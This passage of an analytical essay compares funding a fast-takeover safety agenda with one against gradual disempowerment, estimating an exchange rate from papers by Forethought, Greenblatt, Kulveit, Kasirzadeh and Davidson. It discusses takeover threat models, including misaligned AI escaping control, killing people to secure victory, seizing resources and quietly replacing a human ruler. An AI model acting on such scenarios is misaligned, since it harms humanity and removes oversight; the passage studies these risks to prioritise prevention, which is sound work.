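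If Dichotomy holds, d is close to 1 for any catastrophe, because every catastrophe is a fall from the high cluster to the low one. Suppose the high cluster runs from 90 to 100 and the low cluster from 0 to 10. The smallest fall is 80 and the largest is 100, so d lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Narrower clusters bring d closer to 1.

But Dichotomy leaves open which cluster gradual disempowerment leads to. If it leads to the high cluster, almost nothing is lost and d is close to 0. Someone who accepts Dichotomy therefore still has to estimate the probability q that gradual disempowerment ends in the low cluster. If a fast takeover certainly ends there, the expected loss from gradual disempowerment is q times the expected loss from a fast takeover, and B is better when q is above 3/7. Averaging is safe here because the gap between the clusters provides a fixed external unit, which the uncertain ratios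 in the previous section lacked.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

An action can make the future better without making a catastrophe less likely. To separate the two effects, Forethought compares an action x with a baseline action b, in which the same time or money is wasted. Px is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if we take action x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if we take action x and no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If the future is worth nothing after a catastrophe, the gain from x is

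(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. According to Maxipok, in the highest-stakes decisions, an action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

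Forethought gives a hypothetical case in which following Maxipok leads to the worse option. In it, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. That government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable from then on.

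Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives without the world government. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 100 and Kx is 95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so expected value falls by 4, from 99 to 95. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because the 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe. In expected value, the world government would be worth having only if the extinction risk without it were above 5%.

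A safety agenda could have the same flaw. Suppose agenda A puts all advanced AI under a single authority, and this raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 76% to 80% if fast takeover is the true model. If the authority also made the surviving future 5% less valuable, the trajectory impact would be 0.8 × −5 = −4, which would cancel the 4-point gain.

### Giving each catastrophe its own remaining value

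The formula above values the future after any catastrophe at zero. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) makes nearly the same simplification, although it accepts that a future after a misaligned AI takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. It treats a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100% is the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This test is much stricter than Greaves's. Under Forethought's test, a future in which a disempowered humanity achieved 1% of the best feasible value would not count as a catastrophe, even if humanity would have achieved 50% had it stayed in control.

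To compare threat models, we need to put the remaining value back in. Take one threat model at a time, and let Rx be the expected value of the future if its catastrophe happens despite action x, with Rb for the baseline. The gain from x under that model is then

(Px − Pb)(Kb − Rb) + Px(Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px)(Rx − Rb)

The first term is now the reduction in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by what the catastrophe would destroy. The third term is new and covers making the world after a catastrophe less bad.

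The exchange rate follows from the first term. Write KF and RF for the baseline values if fast takeover is the true model, and KG and RG for those if gradual disempowerment is. Then

d = (KG − RG) / (KF − RF)

Suppose the future is worth 100 without a catastrophe under either model, and a fast takeover would reduce its value to 0. If gradual disempowerment would reduce it to 40, d is 0.6, and B beats A by 2.9 to 2.3. A is better only if the future would be worth more than about 57 after gradual disempowerment. The definition of existential catastrophe cannot settle whether it would, because that depends on the two end states.

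The remaining value can also be negative. If a fast takeover led to a world as bad as the good future is good, RF would be −100 and d would fall to 0.3, which would put A ahead by 2.15 to 1.7. Forethought's *Better Futures* series leaves such futures out. Fin Moorhouse, one of its authors, explained in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that leaving them out kept the argument focused and that they were likely enough to matter.

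The usual unit leaves out changes in how good the future is with or without a catastrophe. Suppose gradual disempowerment is the true model and agenda B cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 32%, the 8-point reduction in the two-agenda example. Securing incomes and political influence might also raise the value of a future without catastrophe from 100 to 102. If people lose their influence anyway, they might keep more of their property and legal rights, which could raise the value of that future from 40 to 50.

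| What changes | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of catastrophe | 0.08 × (100 − 40) | 4.8 |
| Better future without a catastrophe | 0.68 × (102 − 100) | 1.36 |
| Better future after a catastrophe | 0.32 × (50 − 40) | 3.2 |
| Total | | 9.36 |

Counting percentage points of existential catastrophe risk gives 8. This values the lower chance of catastrophe at 8 instead of 4.8 because it treats the catastrophe as a total loss. It also omits the other 4.56. The two errors partly offset each other here, but they may not always.

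The third term also matters for work on fast takeover. Forethought suggests choosing the goals we try to give AI systems so that if a superintelligence escapes control and disempowers humanity, it still produces a good future. Such work could be valuable even if it did not reduce the chance of takeover.

### Surviving and flourishing

The trajectory term could be much larger than it appears from these numbers. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes Surviving (avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment) from Flourishing (how good the future is if we avoid them). In its illustrative example, the chance of surviving this century is 80%, and the future if we survive is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 80%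 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If the chance of surviving is 95% and the future is worth 5%, the ratio is 361.

With the same numbers, the 8 percentage points of catastrophe probability that agenda B removes are worth 8% × 10% = 0.8% of the best feasible value. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 11% of the best feasible value would be worth just as much, but an agenda that did this would score zero if measured by how much it reduces the probability of existential catastrophe.

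These ratios measure how much there is to gain, not how much an extra dollar would achieve. MacAskill thinks the best argument against prioritising Flourishing is that it is difficult to make progress on. Forethought roughly estimates that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable. *Beyond Maxipok* proposes the intermediate target of getting the world to a point where it can begin a good process of reflection on what to do with the future. It presents this as a complement to reducing existential risk.

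Reducing existential risk by one percentage point may also be worth less in some worlds than in others. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, and its surviving future is worth 19% of the best feasible value. A badly run world has a 38% risk, and its surviving future is worth 1%. On average the surviving future is worth 10%. But if our work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we are in the badly run world, so the future we saved is worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of what we would have assumed.

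This affects d because KG and KF may differ. If the expected future is worth 10 when we avert a fast takeover and 4 when we avert gradual disempowerment, d is 0.4 even if both catastrophes leave nothing of value. A would then lead slightly, 2.2 to 2.1. The correlation could also run the other way. If a given amount of computing power can support far more capability than we think, takeover is more likely, but the same computing power might also produce more value if we avoid takeover. Forethought finds this consideration weaker than the one about badly run worlds, but calls the matter debatable.

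### Whether good futures converge

Most of these corrections would be small if the value of the future were dichotomous, meaning either close to zero or close to the best possible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* acknowledges that ensuring survival is worth more if survival very likely leads to a near-best future. It might do so because societies improve over time. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would eventually approach the best possible path. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%.

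Forethought responds with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep the same aims. Even without a dictator, people could misjudge what is good, or earlier decisions might prevent them from acting on their judgement.

One economic argument for convergence does not require people to become selfless. The more someone spends on personal comforts, the less each further purchase adds, whereas helping twice as many others may seem twice as good. Someone with a weak concern for morality and an astronomical fortune would then spend nearly all of it on moral aims. Forethought answers that some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as wanting to own as many star systems as possible. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand for resources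 is unlimited too. People can also be wrong about morality and might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a god they worship.

Even if we accept convergence, it does not clearly favour agenda B. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a society run by AI systems might also converge on the right moral view. Gradual disempowerment would then end in the high cluster, d would be close to 0, and A would be the better choice. But some takeovers might end in the high cluster for the same reason, which would reduce A's main benefit too. Choosing B because of convergence requires explaining why human societies would converge on the right moral view but the systems that replaced them would not.

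### Whether value has an upper limit

Futures would also cluster if total value had a low upper limit. Forethought discusses a version of total utilitarianism in which value rises with the sum of everyone's wellbeing, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. Almost any large and happy civilization would then be close to the ceiling. This fits many people's intuition that a world of a hundred billion free and very happy people, with little suffering and no war, already has much of the value a future could have. Few would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. A ceiling also avoids the conclusion that tiny chances of enormous value should outweigh everything else.

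For Dichotomy to follow, the ceiling has to be low enough that most surviving civilizations come near it, but high enough that we are not already there. The view also has the odd consequence that how much good we can do today would depend on how many happy people lived in the past or live on distant planets. If the universe already contains a vast amount of value, the curve is almost straight over the small range our contribution covers, and we should act much as though there were no ceiling.

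Forethought also objects that a lower limit on value is much less plausible than an upper one. A solar system full of tortured beings seems to become about ten times worse if it contains ten times as many of them. If value had an upper limit but no lower one, futures below zero could vary continuously in value, and Dichotomy would fail. Civilization could reach about 10²² star systems, so the worst feasible future would be much further below zero than the best could be above it. Even a tiny chance of such a future would then make human survival bad in expectation, and reducing extinction risk could be harmful.

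If value has a low ceiling, the comparison between the two agendas depends on what life would be like under gradual disempowerment. If people lost their influence but lived happy lives in large numbers, most of the value would remain, so d would be small and A would be the more valuable agenda. But d could exceed 1 if they lived in misery, because value has no floor.

### Whether the best uses of resources are rare

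A different argument for Dichotomy assumes that the best use of resources is far better than nearly all the others. Forethought calls this hypothetical best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computer hardware produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilization that does anything else with its resources achieves almost no value compared with one that makes valorium. The paper's precise version of the assumption is that near-best uses produce, on average, more than a thousand times as much value per unit of resources as the other likely uses that have positive value.

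The word "likely" matters because nearly every arrangement of matter is worthless, but future people will not choose arrangements at random. Evidence about the likely uses is mixed, and Forethought remains agnostic. In one survey it cites, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same. Most people would also probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. That suggests the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better, unless we are failing to imagine it. Humans did not evolve to feel the greatest possible happiness, so our own experience may be a poor guide.

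If this view is right, a fast takeover and gradual disempowerment would both leave almost nothing of value unless AI systems happened to make valorium. But a future in which people stayed in control would probably be worth little too. *The case for trying to make good futures better* gives a simple model of this kind, with a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future. All other surviving futures are worth 1% as much as a near-best one. The probability of existential catastrophe is 10% if only extinction counts, but 91% if losing 99% of the possible value also counts.

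In this model, reducing the chance of takeover by one percentage point therefore reduces the chance of a near-worthless future by only about a tenth of a point. If a near-best future is equally likely after averting either catastrophe, this discount cancels out of d and B still wins. If one of the two worlds is more likely to produce valorium, averting a catastrophe there is worth proportionally more.

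### Divided resources and uncertainty

One reply to all these arguments is that different groups may control different parts of space and use them differently. Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, the future could have any value between roughly 0% and 100%, depending on how much of space valorium's supporters control. Forethought thinks the holders of a star system could probably defend it against a much better-resourced attacker, so the initial division of space might last.

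In a simple case, disempowered people keep a share of all resources and use it as well as they would have used the whole, while the rest goes to waste. If they keep 10%, d is 0.9. A becomes the better choice only if they keep more than 57%. One reader of the paper objected that a division among a vast number of groups might have the opposite effect. The differences would average out, so most surviving futures would have similar value, and the priority would be to avoid extinction before the division.

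The other reply is that we are unsure about all of this. If we give some probability to a distribution with two clusters and some to a smooth one, the average has weight in the middle and Dichotomy fails. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a view on which d is 1 and a view on which d is 0.2, and a fast takeover loses the same amount on both. The average d is 0.6, so B is better. If the stakes were much higher on the first view, the average would be closer to 1, but to find out whether they are, we would have to compare value between moral theories. Forethought warns that giving more weight to views with higher stakes has no obvious stopping point, since for every extreme view there is a more extreme one that is not much less probable.

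### Whether other changes last

Maxipok could also be right for a reason unrelated to clusters. Perhaps the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, including those of dictatorships and changes in values. But Forethought points out that this would support a narrower rule of maximizing the chance that a civilization of human origin survives. Preventing AI takeover would not be a priority under that rule, because AI systems that killed everyone would be a civilization of human origin. Neither catastrophe in the two-agenda example would then have much lasting effect, so the choice between the agendas would depend on nearer-term harm.

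Forethought thinks a lasting lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since they can copy themselves, store backups and check whether their goals have changed. A loss of human influence might become permanent in the same way, and its effects would then not fade over time.

### A weaker form of Dichotomy

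In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that Forethought used an unusually strong version of Maxipok, which needed an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy to support it. Maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false. It should be judged by whether it leads to good decisions more often than other rules people might realistically follow. Showing that better actions exist does not help anyone find them. Another commenter thought governments could more easily agree to avoid ending the world than agree on which values or decision procedures to lock in.

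The first commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, which covers things that could be locked in, have a predictable effect on the long-term value of civilization, and lead away from the best outcomes. The commenter claims that locking in most of these things would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise be, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The commenter accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilization that uses its half well and one that does not.

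If gradual disempowerment is one of the typical cases, it destroys more than 90% of the value, and d is above 0.9 when a fast takeover destroys everything. If we don't know whether it is typical, "most" still sets a lower bound. Suppose only just over half of such lock-ins are that bad and the others destroy no value. The expected loss from gradual disempowerment is then at least 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the loss from a fast takeover, barely above the break-even value of 3/7. B wins by 2.3 to 2.225, but a credence of 0.52 in fast takeover would reverse the result.

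## How much is lost in a fast takeover and in gradual disempowerment

The exchange rate d depends on the outcome of each catastrophe, including how many people survive, how much control they have, what AI systems do with the future, how much suffering there is, and whether anyone could reverse the outcome. Two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about d if one cares mostly about deaths and the other about the distant future. To choose between agendas A and B with a credence of 0.5 in each threat model, they only need to know whether d is above or below about 0.43.

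### How many people would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, as some people think.

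The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial growth. AI systems that kept expanding would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Even a very weak motive to spare people might therefore be enough, and he thinks such a motive is about 85% likely. The systems might care slightly about people, or an alien civilization might reward them for keeping people alive. They could still fail to act on the motive if they were impatient or caught in a race with rival systems. He gives industrial growth a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.

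AI systems could also kill many people during the takeover, since that might make victory more certain. Greenblatt adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction for this, and about 4 more for systems whose goals include killing people or changing them beyond recognition. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

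A commenter on the notes gives only a 10% to 15% chance that AI systems would care about people even a little. The commenter argues that developers who could make a system care about actual people would probably have been good enough at alignment to prevent the takeover. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back instead of waiting for industrial growth to kill them.

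If only deaths count, Greenblatt's estimate makes the threshold for agenda B fairly low. If a fast takeover kills half of humanity in expectation, d exceeds 3/7 whenever gradual disempowerment would kill more than about 21%. If a takeover is certain to kill everyone, the threshold is about 43%.

Greenblatt himself doesn't think such numbers should change most people's priorities. Even if everyone survived, AI systems would hold nearly all the power, and he expects them to do much worse things with the future than people would.

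### What gradual disempowerment leaves people with

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives examples of how much institutions depend on people and what can happen when they don't. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens than governments funded by taxes, and they tend to be less responsive to them. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep such ideologies alive without human followers.

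A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. For example, if the state supports everyone who can no longer earn a living, it gains economic power over them at the same time as it stops needing their taxes, which turns an economic problem into a political one.

The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

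| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People may become richer while almost all economic activity comes to serve AI operations | AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | Human art and media flourish at the margins of a culture that AI systems shape | People cannot follow the culture around them, and ideologies that spread through AI systems use them |
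| State | Crime falls and public services improve, but elections decide little | The state treats people as a threat or an inconvenience |

Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of the milder cultural outcome. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists create and share more work, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such an outcome is not obviously bad in itself. For the harsher economic outcome, they compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

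Extinction is possible too, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion or war. He thought the last people would most likely die in the 2040s. If only deaths count and a fast takeover kills half of humanity, d is 2 for Critch's version of gradual disempowerment and close to 0 for the comfortable version.

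### A gradual path to collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual path that ends in collapse instead of a thriving AI economy. It contrasts this accumulative hypothesis with a decisive one, which is close to fast takeover. In the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent system causes the catastrophe. Each resource it acquires makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing in the economy or the state is strong enough to stop it. In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each do limited damage to some part of society. The damage adds up and interacts until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which civilization can't recover.

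Her illustration, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

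Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. If a fast takeover would destroy everything of value and survivors of a collapse have a probability r of recovering fully, then d is 1 − r, and Agenda A is the better choice when r is above about 57%.

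Recovery looks harder in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even though that world is much richer. Past tyrannies needed human soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders, and regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually fell. A state with automated police and soldiers would not need people to carry out its orders and could survive without meeting their needs. It might also predict a revolt early enough to prevent it.

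*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats both papers as scenarios of gradual disempowerment. The grouping is reasonable for a study of causes, but a single d for the whole group has to average very different endings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gradual disempowerment has a 20% chance of ending in extinction, a 30% chance of a collapse with even odds of recovery, and a 50% chance of comfortable powerlessness. If extinction is as bad as a fast takeover, the first two endings contribute 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35 to d. The comfortable ending then needs to be only about 16% as bad as a fast takeover for d to reach 0.43.

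### How much a comfortable life is worth without control

Kulveit and colleagues would count even the comfortable ending as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. Greenblatt's resource estimate helps explain how someone could hold this view. If people could live on less than a billionth of the available resources, and value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, their comfort adds almost nothing to the total value. Both catastrophes then destroy nearly all the value, so d is about 1, as it is under Dichotomy if both futures end in the low cluster.

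Giving more weight to people now alive lowers d. Suppose they account for half of what is at stake and the long-term future for the other half. A fast takeover that kills half of humanity and wastes the long-term future loses 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Comfortable powerlessness loses only the long-term future, or 0.5, so d is 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 and B is still better. For A to be better, people now alive would have to account for more than about 73% of what is at stake.

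This calculation treats powerlessness as harmless to the people who live through it. Someone who thinks self-government is part of a good life would count the loss as larger, though a takeover would also deprive its survivors of self-government.

### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to seize power, doubts that gradual change would disempower everyone. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies and land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to these owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because computing power is quick to produce. Governments could tax anything above that. People with money would also remain the main customers for culture, so there would be a market for work that is good for them.

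Davidson thinks the same is true of the state. Presidents and the heads of leading AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and only a few dozen people would have to agree to prevent this. All this assumes that developers can make AI systems do what they intend. On that assumption, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss the concentration of power, but they think much of that power might pass to AI systems, some of which might in effect own themselves.

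Davidson also rejects the idea that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI could handle complex problems better and might even increase people's effective control over their situation. Refusing to hand over decisions could therefore be a serious mistake. If he is right, a world in which people make almost no important decisions may have lost nothing, and d would be 0 or even negative for that ending.

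The size of the loss depends heavily on what "well-aligned" means. An AI can follow people's present wishes, including a wish not to have their beliefs questioned, and still lead them to a result they would regret. An AI that overrode those wishes for their own good might produce a better result, but people would no longer control that result.

Davidson finds one version of complete disempowerment more convincing than he expected. In it, AI systems serve people imperfectly but don't seek power. Anyone who wants to compete has to use them, and people adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Eventually the systems spend more than 99% of resources on things that no human values, although nobody has to die. For someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, d would be close to 1. But Davidson suspects that such half-aligned systems would not last, because developers would set millions of them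 to work on alignment, and the systems would either make real progress or turn out to be more misaligned than they had seemed.

### Rule by a few people compared with rule by AI

If gradual disempowerment usually ends with a few people holding power, d depends on how bad that is compared with an AI takeover. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson says a single person taking over the world might be even worse than AI doing so. But he also considers the possibility that it is only a tenth as bad, and argues that work on preventing it would still be worthwhile because so few people do it.

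In AXRP's *46* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, he ranked AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance. The ranking can't be turned into a value for d, because importance also depends on how likely each event is. He also explained why a coup could have very long-lasting effects. Many people want power, and someone who seized it with AI could hold on to it. Human supporters would lose their leverage, since the ruler could replace them with AI systems. If those systems were secretly misaligned, they would eventually replace the ruler too, making the coup the first stage of an AI takeover.

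Gradual change would probably leave power with more people than a coup would, among them owners of capital, executives and officials. Davidson finds this less worrying than a coup. Borrowing his factor of ten for a rough illustration, suppose gradual disempowerment ends in concentrated human power ten times as often as in the disempowerment of everyone. If concentrated power is a tenth as bad as a fast takeover and the disempowerment of everyone is equally bad, then

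d = (10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) / 11 = 0.18

and A is better. B becomes better once concentrated power is more than about 37% as bad as a fast takeover. Davidson's two remarks about a single ruler, a tenth as bad and possibly worse, fall on either side of that figure.

### Whether a civilization of AI systems would be valuable

The estimates so far have mostly treated resources controlled by misaligned AI as wasted. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* questions this. It argues that an important consideration for a total utilitarian is whether unaligned AIs are less likely than aligned ones to be conscious or to create conscious beings. It finds arguments on both sides and concludes that alignment work might be roughly neutral from this perspective, but is much more clearly beneficial for the survival of the human species or the welfare of people now alive. It concedes that its argument would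 be much weaker if alignment made future beings more likely to be conscious. One commenter objected that the essay misses the main longtermist considerations, and thinks that keeping unaligned AI from controlling resources makes sense for a total utilitarian too.

A related argument makes gradual disempowerment look better than a takeover. The European aristocracy lost relative power in the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. AI systems might likewise gain power through peaceful trade while people live on legally protected property, as retirees live on savings. If the systems' interests count morally, total value could be higher than in a world where humans stayed in charge. In that case d would be negative, and preventing gradual disempowerment would do harm.

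Critics of this argument ask why AI systems far more capable than people would keep respecting human property. Chimpanzees could not have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitat. Even if the law continued to protect human property, AI systems would probably invest better than people and might end up owning nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues mention a bleaker possibility, in which the economy keeps growing but nobody is conscious to enjoy it, which Nick Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children".

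A valuable AI civilization would reduce the loss from both catastrophes, which makes the ratio of the two losses more sensitive to small differences between them. Suppose a future without catastrophe is worth 100. If AI civilization is worth 90 however it begins, each loss is 10 instead of 100, and d is 1. If it is worth 95 after a peaceful handover and 85 after a violent one, the losses are 5 and 15, so d is 1/3 and A is better.

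Either outcome could involve enough suffering that the loss exceeds the entire value of the future it replaces. Greenblatt thinks AI systems that developed strange preferences about people during training could make the world somewhat worse than an empty one, and that systems might also mistreat people to threaten a third party. He considers both unlikely. Absolute disempowerment could also involve great misery, since people might stay alive in a world hostile to them. If a fast takeover reduced the value of the future from 100 to 0 and gradual disempowerment reduced it to −50, d would be 1.5.

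### If other civilizations would replace ours

The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis would change the comparison for a different reason. It holds that little value is lost if humanity never creates a space-faring civilization, because alien civilizations would use most of the same resources about as well. One estimate, which assumes total utilitarianism, is that they would recover 84% of those resources. It also assumes that they would produce 90% as much value from each unit, so they would make up for about 75% of the value lost.

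Both inputs are uncertain. The first relies on a form of evidential decision theory, in which our choices count as evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere. The second is a cautious version of a best guess of 95% to 99%, with an 80% range of 25% to 200% around that guess.

The model has three outcomes. An aligned space-faring civilization from Earth is worth 1, and a misaligned one is worth 0 because it takes resources that aliens might have used well. If Earth produces no space-faring civilization, aliens produce a value C, which is 75% of the average value of a space-faring civilization from Earth. In the optimistic scenario, alignment has a 50% chance of success, and success always leads to a space-faring civilization. If alignment fails, misaligned AI creates a space-faring civilization half the time. A space-faring civilization from Earth therefore has a 2/3 probability of being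 aligned, so C is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. Raising the probability that Earth produces a space-faring civilization would be worth 2/3 per unit if aliens produced nothing, but is worth only 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 if they produce C.

The model then assumes that probabilities near 0 or 1 are harder to change than those in the middle. This gives the following values for equal effort on four kinds of work. In the pessimistic scenario, the chance of alignment is 1% instead of 50%.

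| Kind of work | Optimistic, no replacement | Optimistic, 75% replacement | Pessimistic, no replacement | Pessimistic, 75% replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from nuclear or biological weapons | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Stopping misaligned AI from expanding into space | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Making a space-faring civilization more likely to be aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
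| Splitting effort between the first and third | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Alignment work ranks first in every column. Work on preventing extinction falls from third place to last, below work on stopping misaligned AI from expanding, which had no value without the hypothesis.

The value of d depends on which catastrophe leads to expansion into space. If a fast takeover leads to expansion and gradual disempowerment ends in the kind of collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, the losses in the optimistic scenario are 1 for a fast takeover and 0.5 for gradual disempowerment, so d is 0.5 and B is slightly better. If a fast takeover leaves no space-faring civilization and gradual disempowerment produces an expanding AI economy, the losses are reversed and d is 2. In the pessimistic scenario, C is only about 0.015 and d is close to 1 in both cases.

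The hypothesis could also affect how much good agenda A does. Containment may work best on early, weak AI systems, which might destroy humanity but fail to survive or expand afterwards. If aliens would replace us, takeovers by these systems would lose less value than other takeovers. The model's author speculates that work on controlling AI could even be harmful for this reason, but considers that unlikely.

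### Where the positions fall

None of these writers estimated d, but their assumptions imply rough values when combined with a view of what a fast takeover would cost.

| View | Implied d | Better agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Only deaths matter, and people live comfortably without power | Near 0 | A |
| Only deaths matter, and gradual disempowerment ends in extinction | 2 | B |
| Any permanent loss of control forfeits nearly everything | About 1 | B |
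| Power mostly ends up with a few people, which is a tenth as bad as a takeover | 0.18 | A |
| Power mostly ends up with a few people, which is as bad as a takeover | 1 | B |
| People and AI systems both flourish after a peaceful handover | 0 or below | A |
| Aliens would replace us, and only a fast takeover leads to expansion (optimistic scenario) | 0.5 | B |

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. As the economy changes, researchers will be able to see whether people keep their property and whether AI systems acquire their own. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Researchers can also study how societies recover from collapse, and Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how AI-related disruptions interact. Other factual questions may stay open until it is too late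 to act on the answers. Nobody can observe how many people would survive an AI takeover until one happens, and researchers may never get evidence about distant civilizations.

Even if people agreed on all of this, several of the largest differences in the table would remain. Evidence can't show whether a future with a billion times the resources is a billion times as valuable, or whether people who are healthy and content but powerless have lost something important. Kulveit and colleagues mention that disempowered people might have cheap access to engaging virtual worlds and to drugs that easily produce pleasant states of mind. Two people who expect this to happen could still disagree about whether it makes the outcome better.

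The value of an AI civilization depends partly on facts and partly on moral judgment. Whether AI systems have experiences is at least partly a factual question, and research might make some answers more plausible than others. But a person who learned that the systems were conscious and happy would still have to decide whether their happiness makes up for what humanity lost.

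## What an agenda achieves under each threat model

People who agree on d and on their credences can still disagree about which agenda to fund. The percentage points in the two-agenda example are invented numbers, and a real funder would have to replace them with estimates. The benefit of agenda a under threat model m is

b(a, m) = P(catastrophe if m is true, without a) − P(catastrophe if m is true, with a)

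What an agenda achieves under a threat model is a conditional quantity, because it takes the threat model as given. It is also marginal, because it compares the world with one more project to the world without it. Nobody can observe this difference directly, since at most one of the two worlds will exist, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

A poor estimate is a different problem from a missing unit, though. Agenda A's effect on the chance of a fast takeover catastrophe, in percentage points, has a true value even if nobody knows it, and evidence can improve estimates of it. But someone torn between total utilitarianism and a person-affecting view could know every fact about both catastrophes and still have no value for d.

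### Baseline risk, other people's work and time

An agenda can't remove more risk than there is. In the earlier examples, agenda A cut the chance of a fast takeover catastrophe from 24% to 20%, a reduction of one sixth, and agenda B cut the chance of a gradual disempowerment catastrophe from 40% to 32%, a reduction of one fifth. If the baseline risk of a fast takeover catastrophe were only 3%, a one-sixth reduction would lower it by half a percentage point instead of four.

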